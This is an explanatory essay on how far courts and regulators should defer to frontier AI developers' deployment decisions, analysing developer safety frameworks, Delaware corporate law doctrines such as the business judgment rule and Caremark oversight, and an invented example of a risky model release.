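# How far courts and regulators should defer to firms' decisions to deploy AI

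## What does it mean to defer to a firm's decision to deploy AI?

In law, a reviewer defers when they accept someone else's decision because of who made it or how it was made, even if they might have decided otherwise. American judges often defer to company directors on mergers and to public agencies on technical findings. Courts and regulators now also face the question of whether to defer to companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. When such a company deploys a risky model and someone objects or gets hurt, a judge or regulator may have to decide whether the company's decision was acceptable. They could accept the company's judgment, check how the company made the decision, or decide independently whether it should have deployed the model.

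A company deploys an AI system whenever it makes the system available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to its own staff. Most of the doctrines on how closely a reviewer should examine the decision to deploy come from American law, though European and British courts use some different tests.

### How developers decide

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, decide whether to deploy a model in broadly the same way. Each company writes and publishes a safety framework that sets out which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or halts. The company tests a new model for those capabilities and adds safeguards if the results require them. A few senior people then sign off, and the company publishes an account of the risks.

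Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person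 guiding each step.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release, and must explain in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The two officers approve the report and then tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models already pose. The board may therefore have made no decision of its own on many releases, which makes it harder to apply a doctrine that protects directors' decisions.

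A company can also take on serious risk without launching anything, by scaling up training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks) and kept its largest planned run on hold. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

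Internal deployment is harder for outsiders to see than public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that far less is known about how developers decide on it, although the most advanced systems often go to staff first. For example, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased system called Model 2, more capable than anything the company had then released, to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment. If the company deploys a sufficiently risky model internally between reports, its policy commits it to explain later how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. A court might ask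 the same two questions, but under this policy the company reviews its own decision.

Outsiders see some of this, on terms the companies largely set. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which METR and three other organisations assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

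The frameworks are voluntary, at least in origin, and they change. By the end of May 2026 Anthropic (2026) had put four versions of its policy into effect that year, and the one it lists as current, version 3.4, took effect on July 8. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the February rewrite, dropped an earlier commitment to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The company's reason was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine how fast development goes. That may be right, but it also means that the company decides both how much risk is acceptable and whether a given model exceeds that level. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. A reviewer who defers to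 an AI firm may therefore be deferring to the firm's standard for acceptable risk as well as to its judgment of whether the model meets that standard.

### An invented example

To see what is at stake in that choice, suppose a firm worth $500bn has a new model ready. Releasing it now carries a 1 in 500 risk of causing $2 trillion in harm. Testing for three more months would cost the firm $1bn and cut the risk to 1 in 1,000.

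| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the firm releases now | $4bn | $1bn |
| Expected loss if it tests first | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| What delay saves | $2bn | $0.5bn |
| What delay costs | $1bn | $1bn |
| Net effect of delay | gain of $1bn | loss of $0.5bn |

The columns differ because the firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If the worst happens, it loses $500bn, and other people bear the remaining $1.5 trillion. So a firm that calculates perfectly, cares only about its own money and expects to pay for harm up to its full worth will still release now.

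Using the same figures, suppose the risk of releasing now is *p*. Testing halves that risk, so delay is worth its cost to society when (*p*/2) × $2 trillion exceeds $1bn, which means *p* is above 1 in 1,000. For the firm, delay is worth the cost only when (*p*/2) × $500bn exceeds $1bn, which means *p* is above 1 in 250. When *p* is between those two values, delay is in society's interest but not the firm's.

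Nobody can estimate such a risk that finely. Ziosi and colleagues describe data on rare, severe AI harms as sparse or absent, and warn that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision. If competent people's estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, they cannot say whether the risk is above or below 1 in 1,000. The cost of delay is uncertain too, and the example leaves out what users lose by waiting three months. If that loss is another $1bn, the break-even risk rises to 1 in 500, which is the risk the example assumes, so the expected costs of delaying and deploying are equal.

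### What the firm should do and what a court will ask

A standard of conduct is what the law requires of a decision-maker, and a standard of review is the test a court applies to judge whether the decision-maker met it. The two usually match. For example, a driver must drive carefully, and a court hearing a claim against the driver asks whether he or she did. Company directors are the well-known exception. Eisenberg (1993), in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, explains how and why the two standards differ in corporate law. Eisenberg (2004), in *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law*, argues that nobody can fully understand directors' duty of care without separating them. Jacobs (2015), in *Fifty Years of Corporate Law Evolution*, likewise treats the history of directors' duties separately from that of the courts' tests.

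The gap between the care directors owe the company and what courts enforce can be very wide. Velasco (2021) writes that courts review claims that directors were careless very deferentially, and may not review them at all because company charters can excuse directors from liability for carelessness. The invented firm's board could fall short of what a careful board would do by skipping the three months of testing, and still win in court.

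*The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) treats the divergence between the duty and the test as only apparent and calls Eisenberg's theory an error. If the lenient test is all the law there is, a board may fairly conclude that the law permits a careless release. If the duty exists separately from the test, the release is still a breach, even though courts have chosen not to police it, and a regulator or the company's own lawyers can continue to treat it as one.

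### What makes deference strong or weak

Deference varies most obviously in how closely the reviewer looks, which depends on what is under review. Stein, in *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance*, separates three objects of scrutiny, each with its own kind of deference. Epistemic deference applies to claims of fact and concerns how far the judge should trust the other side's knowledge. Moral deference applies to motives and concerns how far to believe what people say about their own intentions. Institutional deference applies to the action itself, where a judge may conclude that courts are the wrong body to interfere. The invented firm could ask for all three by asking the judge to accept its figure of 1 in 500, its claim that it was not simply racing a rival, and its right to choose between releasing and testing. A judge might well accept the firm's right to choose but reject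 its figure, or the reverse.

The burden of proof can matter more than any of this. Suppose a case depends on whether the risk was above 1 in 1,000, and nobody can prove it either way. The objectors lose if they must prove that it was, and the firm loses if it must prove that the risk was not above that level, even though the judge reads the same evidence equally carefully in both cases.

Reviewers know different things before and after a release. Before it, nobody has been hurt and the firm holds most of the evidence. After a disaster, the reviewer knows the outcome, and a decision that carried a 1 in 500 risk can easily look reckless. But in 499 cases out of 500 the hypothetical release does no catastrophic harm, so there may be no victims and no lawsuit, however carelessly the firm decided. Review after the event therefore mostly catches careless firms that were also unlucky.

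Deference also depends on the remedy. Damages against the hypothetical firm can't recover more than $500bn. An order stopping the release for three months costs the firm $1bn, and is a mistake if the risk was small. An order to reconsider and give proper reasons costs much less, so a reviewer can justify it on weaker evidence. A strict test with a mild remedy may burden a firm less than a lenient test that occasionally bankrupts it.

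### From no review to merits review

Lawyers usually order the tests by how much they leave to the decision-maker. The table states each test as a single question, followed by the version the invented firm would face.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Put to the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing | The firm releases and owes nobody an explanation |
| Business judgment rule | Did the directors act on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest? | Did the board know about the 1 in 500 estimate before it chose? |
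| Arbitrariness review | Did the decision-maker consider the relevant factors and give reasons that fit the evidence? | Why did the firm reject more testing, and do its own test results support that reason? |
| Proportionality | Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim, is it suitable and necessary, and does it cost no more than it gains? | Would a release to selected customers have achieved the aim with less risk? |
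| Merits review | Was the decision right, or at least reasonable? | Should the firm have waited? |

Negligence, the ordinary test when someone sues over an injury, belongs near the bottom of the table, because a court applying it decides whether a reasonable firm would have taken more care. Arbitrariness review developed as a check on public agencies, and proportionality mainly as a check on governments, so applying either to a private AI company would extend it beyond the setting it was developed for.

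Stein objects to ranking tests by degree because courts that do so put different kinds of scrutiny under one label. In corporate law alone, the tests range from whether a decision had "any rational business purpose" to whether a deal showed "fair dealing and fair price". The objection is sound, and it matters most for the tests in the middle of the table. Arbitrariness review concerns the firm's reasons, while proportionality concerns the release's effects on other people, so a well-reasoned release could pass the first and fail the second.

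Courts can also defer to a decision because of how it was made, regardless of who made it. Mitchell (2023) argues that corporate law came to justify deference to directors this way, replacing faith in managers with what she calls proceduralism. Under this approach, judges leave a deal alone if disinterested directors authorise it or shareholders ratify it. Similarly, under process-based review of AI deployment, a firm that followed the right steps would face lighter scrutiny of the outcome. But the steps Mitchell describes are meant to get a good result for shareholders, and none of them involves the people who stand to bear the other $1.5 trillion.

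Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careful, so the court does not ask whether releasing the model was wise and has no decision to defer to. The parties may still dispute whether the model caused the harm, or whether the law imposes strict liability on AI at all, but the firm's reasons for releasing it do not matter. This is attractive when nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 2,000, because the firm makes its own estimate and bears the consequences. But strict liability would not change the firm's decision in the example. The table of losses already assumes that the firm pays for all the harm it can afford, and the firm still releases. At a risk of 1 in 500, it would choose to wait only if it had more than $1 trillion to lose.

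### Who can bring the question

Three routes lead to review, and each one counts a different loss.

Shareholders can sue directors for harming the company, and the business judgment rule governs most such claims. In these claims, only harm to the company counts. On the invented figures, delay would have left shareholders $0.5bn worse off on average, so they have little reason to complain about an immediate release and would have a stronger complaint against a board that waited.

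People injured by the model can sue the firm, and so can public authorities such as a state attorney general. These suits directly address harm to outsiders, and the usual test is much stricter than the one for directors. But they mostly come after the damage, and injured people can collect only what the firm has.

Before release, a legislature or agency can set the acceptable level of risk itself, as in aviation, require evidence, or only oblige a firm to follow the framework it wrote. How much deference the firm gets depends on which approach the rules take. A firm that dislikes an agency's decision can usually challenge it in court, where the judge must decide how far to defer to the agency. If the agency largely accepted the firm's own risk assessment, a judge who defers to the agency in effect accepts that assessment too, and possibly nobody outside the firm has checked the 1 in 500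 figure.

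## When shareholders sue, does the business judgment rule protect a decision to deploy?

The business judgment rule usually protects a decision to deploy. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company and its shareholders, wherever people use the models. Shareholders who think a board released a model recklessly would normally bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The leading cases concern ice cream, aircraft and a Hollywood agent's severance pay, but their tests apply to a model release with little adjustment.

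### What shareholders have to prove

Under the business judgment rule, as the Delaware Supreme Court described it in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), judges start by presuming that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Shareholders can rebut this presumption by showing disloyalty (usually a conflict of interest), bad faith, or gross negligence in how the directors informed themselves. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company and its shareholders. If shareholders don't rebut the presumption, the directors win unless the decision had no rational business purpose, and earning revenue before a competitor does is plainly a rational purpose.

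A chief executive whose bonus depended on the launch date might well have a conflict of interest. Merely owning shares in the company usually doesn't create one, because it gives a director the same interest as the other shareholders. The most important conflict in the invented example is between the firm and the outsiders who would bear most of the harm. Delaware judges don't count that as a conflict of interest, because the directors and the shareholders are on the same side of it.

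Entire fairness is the strictest test in Delaware corporate law, but its purpose is to protect shareholders. Courts developed it for deals in which an insider might take too much. If shareholders of the invented firm rebutted the presumption, the directors could reply that delay would have cost the company more than it saved, and they might still win.

Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must also first ask the board to bring it, or show with specific facts that too many directors can't judge the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this before they can question witnesses, relying largely on public documents and any board records they have obtained.

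### How much a board has to know

The best-known board to fail the test was that of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell the company to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690m. He had chosen the price by working out how much debt the company's cash flow could support, but he didn't tell the board that. The directors met on a Saturday in September 1980, most of them without knowing why, and listened to him for twenty minutes with no documents to study. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range, and nobody asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without having read it.

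The shares had been trading at about $38, so this was a generous premium, and the trial judge thought the board had considered the deal adequately over the following four months. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed and held the directors grossly negligent. It judged their vote only on the information reasonably available to them that day. Under that principle, directors who vote to release a model without enough information can't defend the vote with test results that came in afterwards, though they can reconsider the decision properly. If they voted carefully, a later catastrophe doesn't show that they were careless.

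The court did not require an outside valuation, and it accepted that directors may rely on their own managers' reports, though not blindly. The invented firm's board could therefore rely on its staff's estimate of a 1 in 500 risk. The court faulted Trans Union's directors because they never asked how the proposed share price had been calculated.

Disney's directors did somewhat better and won. The company hired Michael Ovitz, a talent agent, as its president in 1995 and dismissed him fourteen months later with severance worth about $130m. The board's compensation committee had approved his main terms at a one-hour meeting that also covered other business. They had a summary of the terms but no draft contract, and the minutes included no single document that valued the whole package if he left early. After a 37-day trial, the judge found that this fell far short of best practice but was not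 grossly negligent, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. The members knew the value of options Disney had granted earlier executives, and colleagues who had done the calculations had briefed them.

A board that approved a release from a short summary, without seeing the evaluations behind it, would resemble Disney's board more than Trans Union's. Delaware courts examine a board's process, but a board can follow a poor one and pass that review. However, Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* describes the case as the closest Delaware courts had come since *Van Gorkom* to making disinterested directors pay after a trial.

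### Charter clauses that remove damages

The Delaware legislature responded to Van Gorkom in 1986 by allowing a company's charter to excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. According to Open Casebook, most large corporations, including Disney, adopted such a clause. A charter can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of the law, and the clause covers only damages, so a court can still issue an order against the company. But where a company has such a clause, shareholders generally can't recover damages from directors for an ordinary careless decision if the board had no conflict of interest.

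Shareholders' lawyers therefore have good reason to describe careless directors as acting in bad faith. In the Disney case, the Delaware Supreme Court blocked the easiest version of this argument by holding that gross negligence alone is not bad faith. Bad faith does include intending to harm the company and consciously disregarding one's responsibilities as a director. So a board that never thought to ask about the model's hacking ability is in a better legal position than one that knew it should ask and decided not to.

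Executives have less protection than directors, at least on paper. A 2022 amendment to Delaware law lets company charters shield senior officers from liability, as they can directors, but not from claims on the company's behalf. This could matter at Anthropic, where two officers make the final decision on a release. But the board normally decides whether the company sues its own officers. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, dismissed claims against thirteen officers because Boeing's directors were capable of making that decision.

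Boards may also delegate decisions to deploy. In the Disney case, the court accepted that a committee could set Ovitz's pay and that the chief executive could dismiss him without a board vote. If a board has properly delegated release decisions, it may have made no decision for shareholders to challenge, and they would have to argue instead that it failed to supervise.

### The duty to watch for danger

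The oversight duty is named after Caremark, a health-care company prosecuted over payments for patient referrals. In the company's 1996 case, the Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about their company's central risks. Directors breach the duty if they don't try to set one up, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces. Delaware courts treat either failure as disloyalty, so the charter clause doesn't protect directors. But the courts also made the claim very hard to win. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes their description of it as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

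In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit by a shareholder of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, get past the first stage. According to the court, a listeria outbreak in early 2015 forced the company to recall all its products, shut all its plants and lay off more than a third of its workforce. Sullivan & Cromwell (2019) report that the contamination was linked to three deaths. JD Supra explains that Blue Bell's managers told the board about general operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this wasn't enough when safety was "mission critical" to the business.

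Boeing's directors lost a similar argument in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board had no regular process for discussing it, and that after the first crash the directors treated the matter largely as a public-relations problem. The Court of Chancery allowed the claims against the directors to proceed, and the parties settled. The settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, called for a payment of $237.5m to Boeing, so the victims' families had to seek compensation elsewhere. It also required an independent safety committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate people as chair and chief executive.

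Catastrophic misuse of a model is surely as critical a risk to a frontier developer as listeria is to an ice-cream maker. A board that let managers decide whether to tell it about a dangerous capability would be in Blue Bell's position. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly avoided this because their frameworks make particular people and board-level bodies responsible for safety. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI leaves the oversight standard unchanged but affects how directors prove good faith. He is mostly concerned with boards that use AI to monitor their companies, but his point about proof also applies to developers. Directors with minutes showing that they discussed the risks, asked questions and followed up will be very hard to sue.

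### Bad bets and broken laws

Oversight claims that survive an early motion to dismiss generally involve a company that broke a statute or regulation, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* points out. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors responsible for dangerous but lawful risks.

After Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages, its shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had ignored signs of trouble in the housing market. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed this oversight claim because it would have required a judge to decide, with hindsight, whether the directors had evaluated a business risk correctly.

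The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. Hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's software and used it to break into its customers' systems. Shareholders argued that the board had neglected cybersecurity, a central risk for a software company. The court dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the following year. The judge reasoned that how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business decision for directors where no law requires particular precautions. He noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which they might be. An AI developer's directors could make much the same defence if customers used its model for cyberattacks.

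The second case against Boeing shows how far the defence reaches. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the judge who had allowed the first suit to proceed dismissed this one. The board now discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with reports the directors had received about manufacturing problems, but the Delaware Court of Chancery said that treating them as red flags would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A warning counts only if the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies conscious disregard, and it must concern something similar to what later went wrong.

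The judge had a point, because boards that could be sued over every report they read would soon ask for fewer reports. But she set a very high bar for shareholders. Boeing employees had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and in 2023 managers told the board that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Since managers were still working on the problem, she did not count this as a red flag. An AI company's board could presumably hear every quarter that people were still getting round a model's safeguards and face little risk from shareholders as long as the company kept trying to fix the problem.

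Boeing's shareholders also attacked its production schedule, which they said the company could not meet safely and legally. The court held that production targets are business decisions, which judges presume directors make in good faith. It also counted in Boeing's favour that the company had postponed targets when problems arose. Courts will probably treat AI release dates the same way, so shareholders would have to show that the directors knew the company could not meet the date without breaking the law.

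New AI safety statutes could bring some releases within the stricter rule. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so directors who knowingly let the company skip a test that its framework requires are doing more than taking a business risk. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly have the company break the law for profit are disloyal, even if the company makes money from it. The Court of Chancery applied that principle in 2011 to Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to save money.

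A law of this kind makes it illegal for a company to break a framework that the company itself writes. If the invented firm never promised three more months of testing, it doesn't break such a law by releasing now. It can also reduce its directors' risk of liability by promising less next time. Directors who honestly misread the framework would probably not be liable either, since bad faith requires knowledge of the violation. If a legislature set a maximum acceptable risk, as aviation regulators do, many more safety lapses would break the law.

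### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. They should therefore consider the harm to outsiders in the invented example.

It is much less likely to matter in court. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the other people whose interests directors must balance. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2m if that is less. The form mostly helps a board that wants to be cautious. In the invented example, shareholders would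 have little chance of successfully challenging a decision to delay, and only a slightly better chance of successfully challenging a decision to release.

In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on conditions that further limit its directors' discretion. On safety and security, the operating company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend the operating company's board meetings but can't sit on the board.

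These conditions change what the directors may lawfully weigh, so the hypothetical board could not cite what delay would cost the firm. It could still argue that a careful developer serves humanity by staying ahead of careless ones, and a judge in a shareholder suit would probably ask only whether the directors honestly believed this on adequate information. The attorney general may be the more serious threat, because she doesn't need to own shares to allege that OpenAI has ignored its commitments.

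Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public sets out an unusual division of votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, can elect a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust could choose directors who would rather wait than release, which may do more for safety than any lawsuit. If it doesn't, public shareholders will have no power to vote the board out, and a suit would face the same business judgment presumption as at any other Delaware company.

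*Musk v. Altman* offers no guidance on whether a board may release a risky model. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaking the company's nonprofit promise. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. A verdict on the merits might have clarified how far courts will enforce a promise to put safety or the public first, but the dispute was about OpenAI's structure rather than the release of a model.

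In Fortune the same day, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis proposed a "social business judgment standard". Companies would set safety policies with documented expert advice, named decision-makers and stated reasons, make senior officers responsible for carrying them out, and report on compliance to an independent board committee. He argues that courts can judge whether a board took these steps seriously, as they already do when a board sells a company. Courts can do this, but the Disney ruling shows that they currently demand very little, so his proposal would need a stricter test as well as more required steps.

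### Germany and Britain

Germany wrote its business judgment rule into its stock corporation statute in 2005. Directors commit no breach if, in making a business decision, they could reasonably assume that they were acting for the company's benefit on adequate information. The rule resembles Delaware's, except that the burden of proof is on the directors, who have to show that they acted with proper care. A company's charter can't excuse them from liability in advance. If nobody can establish how well the invented board had informed itself, its members would probably win in Delaware and could lose in Germany.

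Britain has no formal business judgment rule. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and it voids any provision excusing them from liability for negligence. On paper, British directors are considerably more exposed to liability than American ones. But the Act also requires them to do what they themselves consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for its shareholders, while taking into account factors including the community and the environment.

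British judges are reluctant to replace directors' business judgment with their own. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned a few shares in Shell, sought to sue the company's directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused permission, reasoning that the directors had to weigh many competing considerations and that courts were badly placed to interfere. A shareholder who objected to a model release would face the same difficulty. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, calls the duty to act in the company's best interests flexible enough for the technology but rarely enforced.

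### The invented board in court

Suppose the invented firm's directors read the 1 in 500 estimate, ask how staff reached it, hear the case for three more months of testing and vote to release because a rival is close behind. None of them has a conflict of interest, and no law requires the extra tests. If shareholders sued in Delaware, the directors would very probably win without a trial, even if the release caused the full $2 trillion in harm.

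Different facts would give shareholders a better chance:

| What the board did | Likely result in Delaware |
|---|---|
| Approved the release after a short talk that never mentioned the risk estimate | Possibly gross negligence, but a charter clause would rule out damages |
| Had no system for getting risk estimates from staff | An oversight claim could go ahead, as it did against Blue Bell's directors |
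| Heard about the risk regularly while managers worked on it without much success | Dismissal, as in the second Boeing case |
| Knew that the release broke a safety law and approved it anyway | Bad faith, with no protection from the business judgment rule or the charter |

If the worst happened, the firm would owe far more than it was worth, and its claims against its directors would pass to whoever ran its bankruptcy. That person would act for the creditors, including the people the model had harmed, so outsiders might benefit from a claim against the directors. But the claim would still have its weaknesses, including the presumption and the charter clause, and the directors' savings and insurance would cover only a tiny part of what the firm couldn't pay.

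## Do the reasons for deferring to directors hold when outsiders bear the risk?

American judges defer to directors partly because they think deference makes shareholders better off. That gives people who own no shares little reason to accept a board's decision. Other arguments for deference are that judges have limited ability to assess business decisions, and that people lose out when a useful product arrives late. Those arguments could apply to everyone, whether or not they own shares.

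### The case for leaving boards alone

Judges rarely know how to run a company. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to stop the Ford Motor Company from spending its surplus on a bigger factory because "judges are not business experts". Horton (2021), in *The "Significant Social Policy Issue" Exception to the Business Judgment Rule*, finds the same view in Justice McNeilly's dissent in the Trans Union case. McNeilly thought the directors had the experience and knowledge to judge a price on the spot. The five inside directors had served on the board for a combined 68 years, several of the outside directors had run large companies, and a month before the vote the board had heard the results of an eighteen-month consultants' study of the business.

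Investors also want boards to take chances. In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), the founder of a struggling food company complained that its new managers had borrowed heavily for a factory and new product lines, and had destroyed the business in eighteen months. Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed his claim. Allen reasoned that shareholders can't lose more than they invested and can spread their money over many companies, so they do best when every board picks the project with the highest expected return. A director who could be held liable has different incentives. Suppose she owns 0.1% of a company that is considering a project with even odds of making $300m or losing $100m. Her share of the expected $100m gain is $100,000. If the project fails and there is a 1 in 100 chance that a court would make her pay the whole loss, her expected bill is $500,000 when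 she votes, so she votes against a project that her shareholders would want.

The public can also gain from this boldness. Horton repeats two favourite examples of companies that risked the whole company on one product: Boeing with the 707 airliner, and IBM with its System/360 computers, which cost more to develop than the atomic bomb.

Courts also see an unrepresentative sample of decisions, because people sue over the projects that failed, and hindsight makes those look reckless.

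The last argument is that delay also harms people. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally favours light regulation, made this case to the White House's science office in 2025. It recommended applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and gathering evidence before writing new ones. Regulators who wait can write a better rule later, but a bad rule tends to stay because no competitor can replace it. ICLE gives the example of General Motors, which asked in January 2018 for an exemption to build a self-driving car. The regulator took fifteen months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without an answer. Medical software that looks for tumours could improve with every scan, but a rule requiring new approval for each significant change would keep it at its first and least accurate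 version. Patients whose tumours it then missed would be harmed by the rule without knowing it.

ICLE also wants agencies to consider how AI rules affect American competitiveness. Many people in the industry go further and say that if American firms wait while foreign firms don't, the danger will arrive anyway and other countries will get the benefits.

### Judging a decision after the accident

The best-known evidence on hindsight in negligence cases is an experiment with 76 Stanford students. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played them a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter. Without an operator, ice and debris might jam beneath the bridge and cause a $1m flood. The operator was therefore worth paying for if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10%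 a year, and the recording included instructions to apply that test.

Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before anything had happened, and 24% of them would have hired an operator. The other 51 heard almost the same testimony as a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, with 56% of those who heard it finding the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

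The experiment was small, the students decided alone rather than as a jury, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. People are also more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. But later experiments on negligence have found the same pattern, and the effect grows with the severity of the harm, which makes catastrophes especially hard to judge fairly. Conklin (2022) quotes an earlier study that found attempts to correct the bias had been "largely unsuccessful". Two errors may contribute to the pattern. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes an accident look more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless. Good records of what a firm knew at the time should help reduce hindsight bias, but it is less clear that they would reduce outcome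 bias.

Hindsight bias is a real problem for courts, but it doesn't justify special treatment for directors. Doctors, drivers and cities face the same bias, and judges still hold them to ordinary care. The experiment is better evidence for moving review earlier, since the students who judged the bridge before the flood also reviewed a decision, but without knowledge of a disaster to bias them. However, Kamin and Rachlinski raise the possibility that people underrate dangers that haven't yet materialised, so early reviewers may be too lenient.

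### Which reasons survive

The argument from expertise still partly holds. An AI developer's staff know far more than any judge about what their model can do, and a court should be slow to replace their test results with its own guesses. But McNeilly was defending directors who had set a price for their own company. Horton argues that directors lose their advantage when a decision depends on harm to health or the environment, because they then have to listen to the people affected and weigh things that are hard to measure, which a career in finance doesn't teach. Knowing exactly how risky a release is doesn't qualify anyone to decide that strangers should bear the risk.

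The argument about spreading risk fails almost completely for outsiders. TriFoods' investors chose their shares, could own others, and would have shared the profits if the new factory had succeeded. A patient in a hospital that loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack made no such choice and cannot diversify away the risk of dying. When Boeing bet the company on the 707, the money at stake belonged mostly to people who had invested in or lent to Boeing, whereas the people who died on the 737 MAX had not chosen to take a risk on the company.

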